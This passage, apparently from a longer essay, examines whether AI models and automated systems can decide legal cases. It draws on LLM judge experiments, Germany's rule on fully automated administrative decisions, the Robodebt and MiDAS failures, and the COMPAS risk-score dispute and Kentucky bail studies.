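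Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that an LLM drafted and they edited, GPT-4o mentioned the sympathetic facts and then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

Their second study, *Silicon Formalism*, used a case that 61 federal judges had decided in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann 2022). The judges had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a car accident. Some sat in an imaginary Wyoming court, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. This is a rule, a test applied by establishing listed facts. Others sat in an imaginary South Dakota court, which applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the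 case. This is a standard, a test that calls for evaluation, though the researchers took it to point to the state where both parties lived.

GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time. The judges did so 52% of the time, about what they would have scored by guessing between the two possible answers. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* also reports scores of 100% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 92% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50% for GPT-4.1. A French account, *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, adds that GPT-5 was equally accurate under the rule and the standard. The judges did somewhat better under the rule, but that difference could have been due to chance.

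This is strong evidence that recent models can apply a settled doctrine to clear facts. However, the experiment covers a single, fairly technical question, and it was published years before GPT-5 came out, so the model's training data may have included it.

### Why the more obedient judge may not be the better one

Posner and Saran point out that GPT-4o decided like the students. They argue that it must therefore be a worse judge than the professionals, unless students are better judges than professionals. Cynthia Norton, an American bankruptcy judge, quotes their view that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because people can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome.

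That argument assumes that whatever changes between law school and the bench is an improvement. In the war crimes case, the judges responded to how sympathetic the defendant seemed, which could equally be wisdom or a bias that helps charming defendants and hurts awkward ones. In the accident case, sympathy had no detectable effect on the judges, so it can't explain why they departed from the law so often. Klerman and Spamann report in a 2021 version of their abstract that many judges chose full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages. That may reflect a view about justice, but they also found that judges who were supposed to apply the modern standard tended to use the older place-of-accident rule, which looks more like habit. The experiments show that judges depart from the law, but not how often they are right to do so.

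The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a 2026 lecture in which Posner offered a better reason for caution. Models learn from the formal reasoning in published opinions, not from whatever actually moved the judges who wrote them. A model's stated reasons may not explain its own decisions either.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) helps explain what this formalism consists of. It compared three LLMs with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments comprising about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to decide on the basis of justice. People weighed both under either instruction. Asking the models to consider sympathy or to predict what judges would do made them a little less rigid, but still far more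 rigid than people. Whoever writes a model's instructions therefore chooses between law and justice for every case it decides, so a court that used one would need to know who wrote them.

### How do newer models do on real cases?

*JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 128 real criminal cases. The models received descriptions of the evidence, with the relevant statutes and precedents, and had to give the charge, the outcome and the sentence. Lawyers had written three judgments for each case. One recorded what the court decided, one applied the statute without regard to the circumstances, and one relied on grounds that the law did not support. The researchers checked which judgment each model's outcome most resembled.

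| Model | Charge exactly right | Sentence exactly right | Outcome closest to the court's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 89% | 85% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83% | 74% | 91% |
| Grok 4.6 | 80% | 76% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 68% | 84% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 48% | 29% | 55% |

The first four are commercial models, and 39 of their 53 misses were closest to the rigid application of the statute. Qwen, a smaller model that anyone can download, more often failed in the opposite direction, by relying on unsupported grounds. Newer models thus still show the formalism that Posner and Saran found, but only in a small share of cases.

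An answer counts as right here if it matches the court's, so a model that copied every judicial mistake would score 100%, and the test could not show that any model was better than the judges. Human judges differ a great deal over sentences, so it is also odd for a model to match one court's exact figure 85% of the time. Tu and colleagues disguised the participants, but they drew the cases from publicly released recordings, so some models may have been trained on accounts of the cases.

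Forecasting what a court will do is different from judging correctly. Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, had four LLMs forecast every case argued in a US Supreme Court term. The models predicted some aspects surprisingly well, but the usual measures overstated their performance.

### Are language models less biased?

The models in Posner and Saran's experiments ignored sympathy, but the law settled the answer in those cases. Irrelevant facts can influence a decision more when the law leaves the answer open. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested five models on short stories that differed in one irrelevant detail. When a company had discriminated against its employees, the models awarded between 1.6 and 3 times as much compensation if the company was prestigious. People also awarded more, by a factor of about 3. An expert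 witness's university affected the models much less than it affected people. But most of the models rated a woman as more moral merely because someone had broken her iPad, and that effect was usually larger than in people.

Liu ran each prompt only about ten times, so small differences between models mean little. The variation between runs is more worrying. When asked to rate how likely they were to impose a death sentence on a scale of 1 to 10, models gave ratings from 3 to 9. A model that answers a choice-of-law question the same way every time can still vary widely on a question of degree.

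In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), LLMs acted as jurors in controversial criminal cases. Their early impressions were hard to shift, and ideology and affinity with the defendant influenced their votes. But the researchers had assigned the LLMs varied juror profiles, so the votes partly reflect how well a model can imitate a biased person and are weak evidence of how a model with no assigned character would decide.

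### Judging the judge by its output

*Chief Justice Robots* (2019), by the American law professor Eugene Volokh, argues that we should assess an AI judge by its results and not by how it reaches them. On this view, Posner's worry about a model's real reasons would not matter. Volokh's test compares a program with, say, ten average human performers on ten tasks, and a panel of experts rates the work without knowing who produced it. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average. It doesn't have to match the best judges, because most litigants don't get them.

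For questions of law, Volokh's measure of quality is persuasion:

1. If a program can write persuasive briefs, it can write a persuasive argument for each possible result.
2. It can then choose the result with the most persuasive argument.
3. If that argument persuades the expert panel, the experts have concluded that the result is correct.
4. A program that passes this test is therefore good enough to decide.

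He would introduce such programs in stages, an approach he calls the "AI Promotion". Software would first have advisory authority, drafting opinions for judges. If judges consistently found its drafts persuasive enough to adopt, the courts could give it final authority to decide cases.

The comparison with average humans is sensible, but ten tasks are far too few. A program that makes a grave mistake in one case in ten has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of getting through ten cases without one. The record used to decide promotion is also unreliable if judges sign drafts without studying them, because no one can tell from a signature whether the judge was persuaded or careless.

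An eloquent opinion can persuade experts by leaving out an inconvenient fact, and they won't notice unless they know the file. Volokh partly anticipates this problem by proposing a different test for findings of fact. A program that weighs arguments by their persuasiveness may also favor whichever side has the better advocate. Suttle and Lillis (2026) point out in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* that a good judge has to be open to persuasion but not controlled by it. To measure this, they take 15 appeals on which real judges disagreed, give a model each case with stronger and weaker advocates on each side, and see how far its decision depends on who is arguing.

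Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, rejects the basis of Volokh's approach. Even if an AI system could accurately predict how a good judge would decide, he argues, its answer would come from correlations between features such as syntax patterns in legal texts. No test score can answer this objection for someone who thinks a litigant is owed a decision made for legal reasons. For someone who mainly wants correct decisions, the objection matters because correlations may fail in cases unlike those in the test. More varied testing can address that concern, for instance by removing a fact that an opinion relies on and seeing whether the decision changes.

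### Errors that repeat

Volokh's test compares one program with one average judge, but legal systems often use several judges, and that changes the comparison. Suppose three judges each decide 10% of cases wrongly, and their errors are independent, so that one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely. The majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or when all three do:

3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.028

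The panel of three judges is wrong in 2.8% of cases. A model that is wrong in 5% of cases and repeats its mistake whenever it sees the same file would still be wrong in 5% of cases if consulted three times. It would make half as many errors as any one of the judges, but nearly twice as many as the three together.

Real judges are not fully independent. They share a legal education, read the same briefs and talk to each other, so an actual panel gains less than this. Many bail and asylum judges also sit alone, and in those cases a model more accurate than the judge would make fewer errors. Independent judges can also decide similar cases differently. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum and immigration cases that found extreme differences between judges even though cases were assigned at random. A claimant whose outcome depends on which judge is assigned might welcome a model that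 treats similar cases alike.

Repeated errors do a different kind of harm. If a model misreads a certain kind of identity document, everyone who has one loses their case, and an appeal to the same model will fail for the same reason. The ability to correct errors centrally, which Huq counts as an advantage, may also be used late, because no other court reaches a different answer that would expose the error.

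Using several models helps only if they fail on different cases. If three models are each wrong in 5% of cases and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be wrong in about 0.7%. But if all three fail together in 4% of cases, no vote among them can bring the error rate below 4%. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, 2026) found signs of shared judgment among 26 LLMs that graded essays from the Thai bar exam. The rubric did not specify how to mark a correct answer that left out a crucial statute. Two of the human examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points, while the third gave 1 or 2. Most of the models agreed with the majority, and none reproduced the third examiner's reading.

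The majority may well have been right about those essays. But an appeal court can see from a dissent that a case is difficult, and on this evidence a panel of 26 models could have graded the same answers without giving that warning. A court that wants several models to check each other needs to measure how often they fail on the same cases, because it can't work this out from their separate error rates.

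## Can the line be drawn between applying rules and making judgments?

Recent language models apply settled rules to clear facts very accurately, but their answers to questions of degree can vary from one run to the next. One way to divide the work, then, would be to let software make the final decision where the law sets a rule. Software could only propose an outcome, for a person to accept or reject, where the law sets a standard such as "reasonable" or gives an official discretion (the freedom to choose among several lawful outcomes).

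A single bail law could contain both kinds of provision. One might require release until trial for anyone charged with a minor theft who has no earlier conviction, and a program could read the record and order the release. Another might allow detention only where no condition of release would reasonably secure the defendant's return, and there the program could only recommend. A risk score wouldn't change this, because although each item in the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a small rule, a judge can't determine from the total what is reasonable.

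The proposal is appealing partly because a court can tell from the statute which side of the line a decision falls on, without testing any software. The person affected also seems to lose fairly little, since, as Huq observed, a human reviewer would be bound by the same rule.

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, distinguished deciding from choosing. Deciding is calculation, and a programmer can write down its steps. Choosing depends on judgment, which draws on a person's experience and values. Weizenbaum thought there were some choices people should not hand to computers, even if computers became able to make them. On this view, working out a housing benefit from a table is deciding, while judging whether a parent is fit to keep a child is choosing.

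Governments have long used machines to apply rules. Langford notes that Norway was already calculating housing benefits automatically in 1972, and that researchers later turned British nationality law into an ordered series of questions leading to a legal answer. But people chose the figures in the housing table and chose to let the table settle every case. A program that only applies rules is still carrying out other people's choices, whether those choices are good or bad.

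### Unclear cases at the edge of a rule

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that every rule has unclear cases at its edge. In his example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers roller skates or a child's toy car. Better drafting can reduce the doubt but not remove it, because general words have to cover situations the drafters never imagined. In unclear cases, somebody has to judge what the rule should mean.

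Suppose a benefit pays more to a claimant who "lives alone", and a woman's partner stays with her four nights a week. The software accepts only a yes or a no, so someone has to make the difficult judgment before the program starts. Either an official makes it, or the woman makes it herself on an online form without knowing how the law defines living alone.

A rule with no vague words can raise a similar problem. An age limit of 18 is precise, but an asylum seeker without a birth certificate may be 17 or 19. Because the evidence is unclear, someone must still decide whom and what to believe.

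The distinction between applying rules and making judgments still holds for most cases, which fall well within a rule's settled meaning. But Hart's point means that nobody can sort whole statutes into those machines may apply and those they may not, because the same sentence of a statute will produce both easy and hard cases. A program with final authority would have to recognise the hard ones and pass them on.

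### How Germany wrote the distinction into law

Germany has enacted something close to the proposal. Since 2017, Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits the automation and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment, according to the text in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*. An authority has discretion when it can choose what to do once the legal conditions are met, such as whether to close a restaurant that has broken hygiene rules. It has a margin of assessment when the courts largely defer to its judgment of whether those conditions are met. Grading an exam essay is a standard example.

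Few fully automated decisions of this kind exist so far. *Germany*, a survey of the country's law on automated administration (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026), gives the broadcasting fee notice and motor vehicle registration as examples. Legal scholars add traffic lights, which German law treats as orders addressed to everyone on the road. Planning decisions, which require officials to balance competing interests, fall on the human side of the line, as do decisions that need third parties to participate or another authority to give an opinion. Police measures also suit automation poorly, because they can severely restrict a person's freedom and officials need to look at each situation.

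The ban on discretion limits what kind of decision a machine may make. The need for a legal provision means that the legislator chooses which decisions to automate, rather than the agency that would save money by automating them.

Critics object that section 35a draws the line in the wrong place. Some German laws depend on whether there is a "prevailing public interest". Courts can review that question in full, so the authority has no margin of assessment, and if the law then dictates the result, it has no discretion either. A machine could therefore, under the wording of section 35a, decide a question that consists almost entirely of weighing one thing against another. Some scholars read the section more strictly to exclude such cases, but Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find no support for that reading in its legislative history. The section bases its line on how far courts defer to officials,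 which is a poor guide to how much judgment a case requires.

The line can also be too strict. A law may give an official a choice on paper when only one outcome would be lawful in a particular case, or an authority may have bound itself through internal guidelines to use its discretion in a fixed way. Automation may be lawful when no real choice remains, and internal guidelines are a borderline case. But whether any choice remains is a legal question that a lawyer would have to answer before the program could run.

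A further weakness is that section 35a restricts only full automation, so an official who accepted every software recommendation would still comply with it. German law places few limits on software that recommends outcomes, although Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn that officials may stop using their discretion and simply accept the recommendation.

The strict test also doesn't cover tax or social welfare, which have separate procedural codes in Germany. Tax offices may automate assessments, and welfare authorities may automate decisions generally, unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. Decisions about basic subsistence therefore fall under this looser test. Bavaria's digital law of 2022 also omits the restrictions in section 35a, but it requires regular checks of the algorithms, and authorities must offer advice and hearings offline.

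If an authority automates a decision without a legal provision that permits it, scholars generally regard the decision as unlawful but not void, so it binds the person until someone challenges it. The courts may even treat the fault as an irrelevant error of form. If the decision needed discretion that nobody exercised, however, the defect is one of substance and may make the decision void.

### Writing the law again in code

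Section 35a assumes that a program applying a rule adds nothing to it. Citron, in *Technological Due Process*, disputed that assumption in 2008. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Legal texts contain gaps, vague words and exceptions that refer to other exceptions.
2. A conventional program needs a definite instruction for every input it will process.
3. Programmers therefore have to settle points that the text left open, usually without expert knowledge of the policy.
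4. Their answers apply to everyone the program processes, so in effect they make new policy.
5. American agencies normally have to publish new rules and invite comments, but nobody gets to comment on the code.

American food stamp law limits unemployed adults without children to three months of help, then lists six exceptions, which refer to further exceptions. A programmer may be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. The program would then apply a clear rule consistently, but the rule would be harsher than the one Congress passed.

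Colorado's benefits system went wrong on a much larger scale. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that no law authorised. A newspaper reported the fault in May 2005, but it wasn't corrected until March 2007. Another rule refused food stamps to people with past drug problems, contrary to state law. Other errors granted benefits wrongly, such as food stamps for students who didn't work the required hours. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions, even though caseworkers formally reviewed and finalised them, and staff entered fictitious data to get round its faults.

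Most of these errors are weaker evidence for Citron's argument than they look. The code contradicted what the law already said, which is bad programming rather than the filling of a gap. Careful testing could have caught many of them. Her argument is stronger where a design decision changes the law without anyone noticing that there was something to decide. In 2005, people in Florida had to apply for benefits online and choose their status from a menu. The menu had no option for a relative claiming on a child's behalf, although state law allowed such claims. Caseworkers couldn't overrule the refusal, because it consisted only of a missing menu option.

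Citron concludes that agencies should not automate decisions that call for a standard, and she treats statutory language that an official "may" act as a sign that automation is inappropriate. She assumes that software fixes the outcome for each set of facts in advance, which is true of a benefits calculator but not of an LLM. LLMs therefore remove one technical reason against automating these decisions.

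Citron also expects the line to move. If machines may apply only rules, an agency that wants to save money has a reason to replace its standards with rules. In Massachusetts, information technology staff talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been hard to automate. An exam board could similarly replace essays with multiple-choice questions, which a computer can mark without assessing anything. Rules are more predictable and leave less room for an official's prejudice, so some of these changes may be improvements. Citron objects that cost and convenience would drive them, rather than the quality of the results.

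Calo and Citron (2020) argue in *The Automated Administrative State* that legislatures give agencies power because agencies are expected to have expertise and to respond flexibly to complicated problems. An agency that can't explain its own software lacks both. In Arkansas, software that replaced nurses' home assessments reduced an amputee's care because he had "no foot problems". This was literally true, but any nurse would have seen that it was the wrong description of his case.

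### Robodebt: a clear rule, wrongly coded

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, tried to recover benefits from people who had supposedly received too much. Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the financial year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13, truthfully reporting that she has no income. Her employer tells the tax office that she earned A$13,000 that year. Robodebt would divide that total by 26 and assume that she earned A$500 every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no work.

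To see how this produces a debt, suppose that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (an invented figure, to keep the sum simple). The system would then find an overpayment in each fortnight without work:

(500 − 100) × 0.5 = A$200

Over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to A$2,600, and the scheme's 10% penalty brings it to A$2,860. She owes nothing.

The result would have been right if the employer had given the exact dates of the job, but employers only had to give the financial year. According to an expert report for the later Royal Commission, described on the policy blog Austaxpolicy, averaging works particularly badly for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

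The legal test in Robodebt was a rule that left no room for discretion, because the Social Security Act based the benefit on a person's actual income in each fortnight. Under the proposal, a machine could have had final authority over that calculation. Robodebt failed because people gave the software a different rule from the one in the Act, not because the software attempted a judgment that only people can make.

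The scheme also removed the officials who used to check whether the figures fitted the person. The Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains that when tax and benefit records had previously not matched, an officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked employers for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year. By Christmas 2016 the new system was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. Recipients now had to disprove the figure, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

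The government asserted at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Murphy (2021) approved a settlement of the resulting class action in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* and declared that a debt decision was not valid if it relied solely on averaged tax data, without evidence that the person had probably earned at a steady rate. That wording leaves room for averaging where such evidence exists, but someone then has to judge whether the evidence is good enough, which the automated process did not do.

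APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024) records that the government decided in 2020 to reduce the averaged debts to zero and that the prime minister apologised that June. The 2021 settlement added about A$112 million. In June 2026, Beach approved a further payment of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million for compensation (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026). The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts the total redress at about A$2.4 billion, which counts all the cancelled debts, including roughly A$1 billion that the government had demanded but never collected.

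The Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted by Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Its account of how the scheme began matters more for the line between rules and judgments. In late 2014, government lawyers raised concerns that averaging might not be consistent with the Act. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet in March said no new legislation was needed and did not mention averaging. The Commission also found dishonesty and collusion to conceal the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

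Germany's requirement of a legal provision might therefore have helped more here than its ban on discretion, because a minister who needed parliament's permission would have had to defend the scheme in public. But it would have helped only if parliament had to approve the averaging formula itself, not merely the use of a computer to calculate debts.

### MiDAS: treating a mismatch as fraud

In 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that compared claimants' reports with their employers' and looked for fraud where the two disagreed. It sent claimants a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If they didn't answer within about ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud without anyone on staff looking at the case. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread a worker's earnings evenly over a period when she had worked only some of the weeks.

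Fraud requires intent, but MiDAS used the mismatch and the claimant's silence as substitutes for it. Neither proves intent, because a mismatch may come from an employer's mistake, a misread question or the averaging itself, and a silent claimant may never have seen the letter. The penalty could reach four times the disputed benefits, plus interest.

The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the system had made without human involvement and concluded that about 93% were wrong. This error rate applies only to those fraud findings, not to all the claims the system handled. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process under the state constitution. The state settled the case for $20 million.

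A legal test can leave officials no choice about the outcome and still require a good deal of judgment about the facts. This test also looks like a rule, because the agency had no discretion to call an innocent mistake fraud and the test listed what it had to establish. But one item was a state of mind, which officials have to infer from evidence that differs from case to case.

### Who decides that the rule fits?

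The distinction is a good guide to where the law requires judgment. A word such as "reasonable" or "may" shows that someone has to evaluate the case, and a program that turns it into a fixed formula has changed the law. The absence of such words is much weaker evidence that a machine can safely decide alone, because someone must still judge whether the code states the rule correctly and whether the case falls under it.

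Officials can make the first judgment before the system starts. Lawyers can write test cases with known answers, including one for a person who works half the year, and compare those answers with the program's results. Citron adds that agencies should publish the code and that systems should keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each decision. Publishing the code would have let outsiders find the averaging formula, but it would have been less useful against ministers and officials who had already received the warning. Whoever checks the system therefore also needs the power to stop it.

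According to Citron, claimants who go to court after the check comes too late face another obstacle. American courts decide how much procedure a person is owed partly by comparing its cost with its benefit, and the expense of hiring an expert to analyze the software may look excessive when only one claimant's benefits are at stake. But a coding error affects everyone in the same position, so Citron argues that courts should also count the thousands of other decisions that the expert's work would correct.

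The second judgment has to happen case by case. German procedural law requires an authority that uses automated decisions to consider relevant facts that a person reports and the automatic process would miss. The tax code goes further and provides three ways for a return to leave automated processing: a risk system flags it as unusual, staff pick it for a random check, or the taxpayer asks for attention in a special section of the form. These exits add little work because most returns never need them. But they depend on the risk system flagging the right cases, and its criteria are confidential.

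Robodebt also let recipients go online and explain the mismatch. This protected few of the people who most needed it, because the system used their average earnings if they didn't respond. Letters went to old addresses, and some recipients confirmed their annual earnings without being warned that the department would use the answer to create a debt. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. The department could therefore expect that in most cases nobody would check whether the average matched what the person had earned.

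## What happened when criminal courts were given risk scores?

Robodebt and MiDAS could bind people without any official looking at the case. American criminal courts, by contrast, have mostly used software to advise judges, who are given a risk score and are free to reject it. Some courts have done this for more than twenty years, and researchers have compared what judges do with and without the scores, including in two randomised trials. Few other uses of the advisory rule are as well documented.

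### Two tools at opposite ends of a case

A judge receives the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) soon after an arrest. APPR's *How the PSA Works* describes its three forecasts. The first is a scale from 1 to 6 for the chance of missing court, on which the man in the bail example falls into Group 4. The second, also from 1 to 6, estimates the chance of a new arrest from seven facts, including age and any earlier sentence of imprisonment. The third is a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new arrest on a violent charge. The PSA does not use race or gender.

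In Dane County, Wisconsin, the court receives Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores and a recommendation at a hearing where lawyers for both sides can argue about them. In parts of Utah, the judge decides alone at this stage, without a hearing, based on the charges, a short sworn statement by the arresting officer, the PSA and the results of an online search of criminal records.

COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe (now Equivant), draws on the criminal file and an interview. It gives three scores from 1 to 10, for the risk of misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. A separate part assesses needs such as housing and treatment for addiction. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose COMPAS in 2012 to help its staff plan supervision and treatment, but the scores also went to judges in the presentence report, the background file a court orders before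 sentencing. Northpointe treats the weights as a trade secret, so a defence lawyer cannot recalculate a COMPAS score on paper, as they can with the PSA.

### The Loomis case

*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, decided by the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016, concerned a man whom prosecutors accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. COMPAS, a risk assessment tool, rated him high risk on all three of its measures. The sentencing judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history while under supervision and the risk assessment, and imposed six years of confinement and five of supervision, out of a possible seventeen and a half.

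Loomis argued that the score had violated his right to due process in three ways:

1. A sentence must rest on accurate information, and he could not check a score whose weights were secret.
2. A sentence must fit the individual, and the score described a group.
3. A court may not sentence on the basis of gender, which COMPAS took into account.

The court rejected all three. Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers in his report, such as how often police had arrested him (12 times), and he could argue that other facts showed the score to be wrong. This safeguard is limited because a defendant who confirms that the form correctly records 12 arrests still can't tell whether the arrests raised his score from 5 to 9 or made no difference.

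On the second claim, the court reasoned that a score used alongside other factors gives the judge more information about the individual. On the third, it accepted that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored gender would be inaccurate for both. Loomis did not bring a claim under the equal protection clause, where an accurate generalisation about men might not have been enough to justify using gender.

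The court did limit how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether he can be supervised safely outside prison. They must also name other factors that independently support the sentence. The court reasoned in part that a sentence serves purposes, such as retribution and deterrence, that a forecast of reoffending doesn't address.

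Every presentence report containing a COMPAS score must now list these limits and add five warnings:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the tool weighs its factors.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- It compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet tested it on a Wisconsin population.
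- Northpointe developed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

### Can a warning enforce the limit?

Loomis's own case gives little reason to think that a written warning keeps risk scores from influencing a sentence. His presentence report warned that the scores are not intended to determine whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor still told the court that they were factors in the appropriate sentence, and the judge cited them when he ruled out probation. The Wisconsin Supreme Court nevertheless found that the score had not been determinative, relying heavily on the judge's statement at a later hearing that he would have imposed the same sentence without it.

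The right question is whether the order would have been different without the score, but a judge defending his own sentence may not know the answer and is not a reliable source on it. The duty to name independent factors that support the sentence doesn't help much, because COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history. The judge explained that the score "reinforced" what he had concluded from Loomis's record and offences. But if a judge has already considered a defendant's twelve arrests, a score that is high partly because of those arrests is not a second piece of evidence. A defendant with a high score will also nearly always have a record that could support a severe sentence on its own, so judges can satisfy the duty most easily in the cases where the score matters most.

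The warnings also don't specify how much a judge should discount a score. A judge who learns that some studies have raised questions about race doesn't know whether to read a 9 as an 8 or as a 5. Chief Justice Roggensack, who agreed with the result, tried to clarify the rule by distinguishing considering a score, which is lawful, from relying on it, which is not. But a transcript in which the judge mentions the score among other things will usually fit either description, and in Wisconsin the defendant must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on something improper.

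Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the strengths and weaknesses of COMPAS on the record in each case. She said the Supreme Court itself had not understood the tool. Its members had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and got few answers, and they had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief. Her proposal would give an appeal court something to review, but judges could probably comply by copying a stock paragraph from case to case. A judge who wrote down a provisional sentence before seeing the score would leave better evidence, because anyone could then check whether the sentence changed.

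### The dispute over race

Two months before the ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores for about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. It found that black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to receive a high-risk rating that turned out to be wrong, while white defendants were more likely to receive a wrong low-risk rating. Northpointe disputed the analysis, arguing that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

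Both sides could be right, as the earlier example of false positives in two groups suggests. The same thing happens when low scores are calibrated too. Suppose each group has 100 people, and in both groups police later rearrest 60% of those with a high score and 20% of those with a low one.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 50 people, 30 rearrested | 20 people, 12 rearrested |
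| Low score | 50 people, 10 rearrested | 80 people, 16 rearrested |
| High scores among people not rearrested | 20 of 60 (33%) | 8 of 72 (11%) |
| Low scores among people rearrested | 10 of 40 (25%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |

The tool is perfectly calibrated, but harmless people in Group A are three times as likely as those in Group B to get a high score, and dangerous people in Group B are more than twice as likely as those in Group A to get a low one. ProPublica reported this pattern. A calibrated tool will always produce some inequality of this kind unless the groups' overall rearrest rates (here 40% and 28%) are equal or the tool predicts perfectly.

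A court could make the false positive rates match by treating only about 17 of Group A's 50 high scorers as high risk, while still treating all 20 of Group B's as high risk. People with identical scores would then be treated differently because of their group. Group A's false negative rate would also rise to 75%, because the court would miss about 30 of the 40 people in that group whom police later rearrest. Group B's would stay at 57%.

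Which inequality matters more depends on what a high score triggers, as does the choice of threshold. If a high score leads to jail, it is hard to justify jailing harmless people in Group A on the grounds that the score was well calibrated.

The arithmetic alone doesn't show that COMPAS is unbiased, because whether a tool is calibrated has to be tested. The Wisconsin Supreme Court noted studies in which COMPAS predicted reoffending better for white offenders than for black ones. For tools used before trial, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 11 studies that found broadly similar accuracy across racial groups, though three studies found lower accuracy for defendants of colour. But the review, like Northpointe, compared what scores meant in each group, so it could have missed unequal error rates like those ProPublica found.

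### Kentucky's judges went back to their habits

Unequal scores harm defendants only if judges act on them. A 2011 Kentucky law made risk assessment mandatory in every bail decision, and Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied its effects using more than a million criminal cases. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), she found that judges set bail quite differently at first, but the number of people released from jail rose only a little. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose, and racial disparities did not change.

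According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Presumably many of those who no longer had to pay would have found the money anyway, which would explain why the overall release rate rose so much less. A study that compares the years before and after a law can't rule out other causes, and Kentucky also switched to the PSA in 2013. Still, judges would not have drifted back to their earlier practice if they had been treating the score as an order.

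Alex Albright, an economist, studied Kentucky's bail decisions in 2019. The risk assessment tool recommended releasing defendants at moderate risk, and judges were more likely to ignore that advice when the defendant was black. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* quotes Stevenson's interpretation that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants and high risk for black ones. So a tool could pass every test of fairness and still lead to unequal treatment, because the people with final authority may interpret the same score differently depending on the defendant's race.

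Kentucky also tried a programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, without bail or a judge's decision. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, estimates that it cut total hours in detention by 43%. The rate of missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points. Rearrests rose by 0.7 points, an increase that could be chance. The automatic rule covered less serious cases than the scores did, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but the difference in size is what one would expect if a binding policy works and the effect of an advisory one fades. The automatic rule could also only release people. The arguments for a human decision are mostly about taking liberty away, so they give a defendant little reason to object to software that can only release him.

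### Virginia's scores at sentencing

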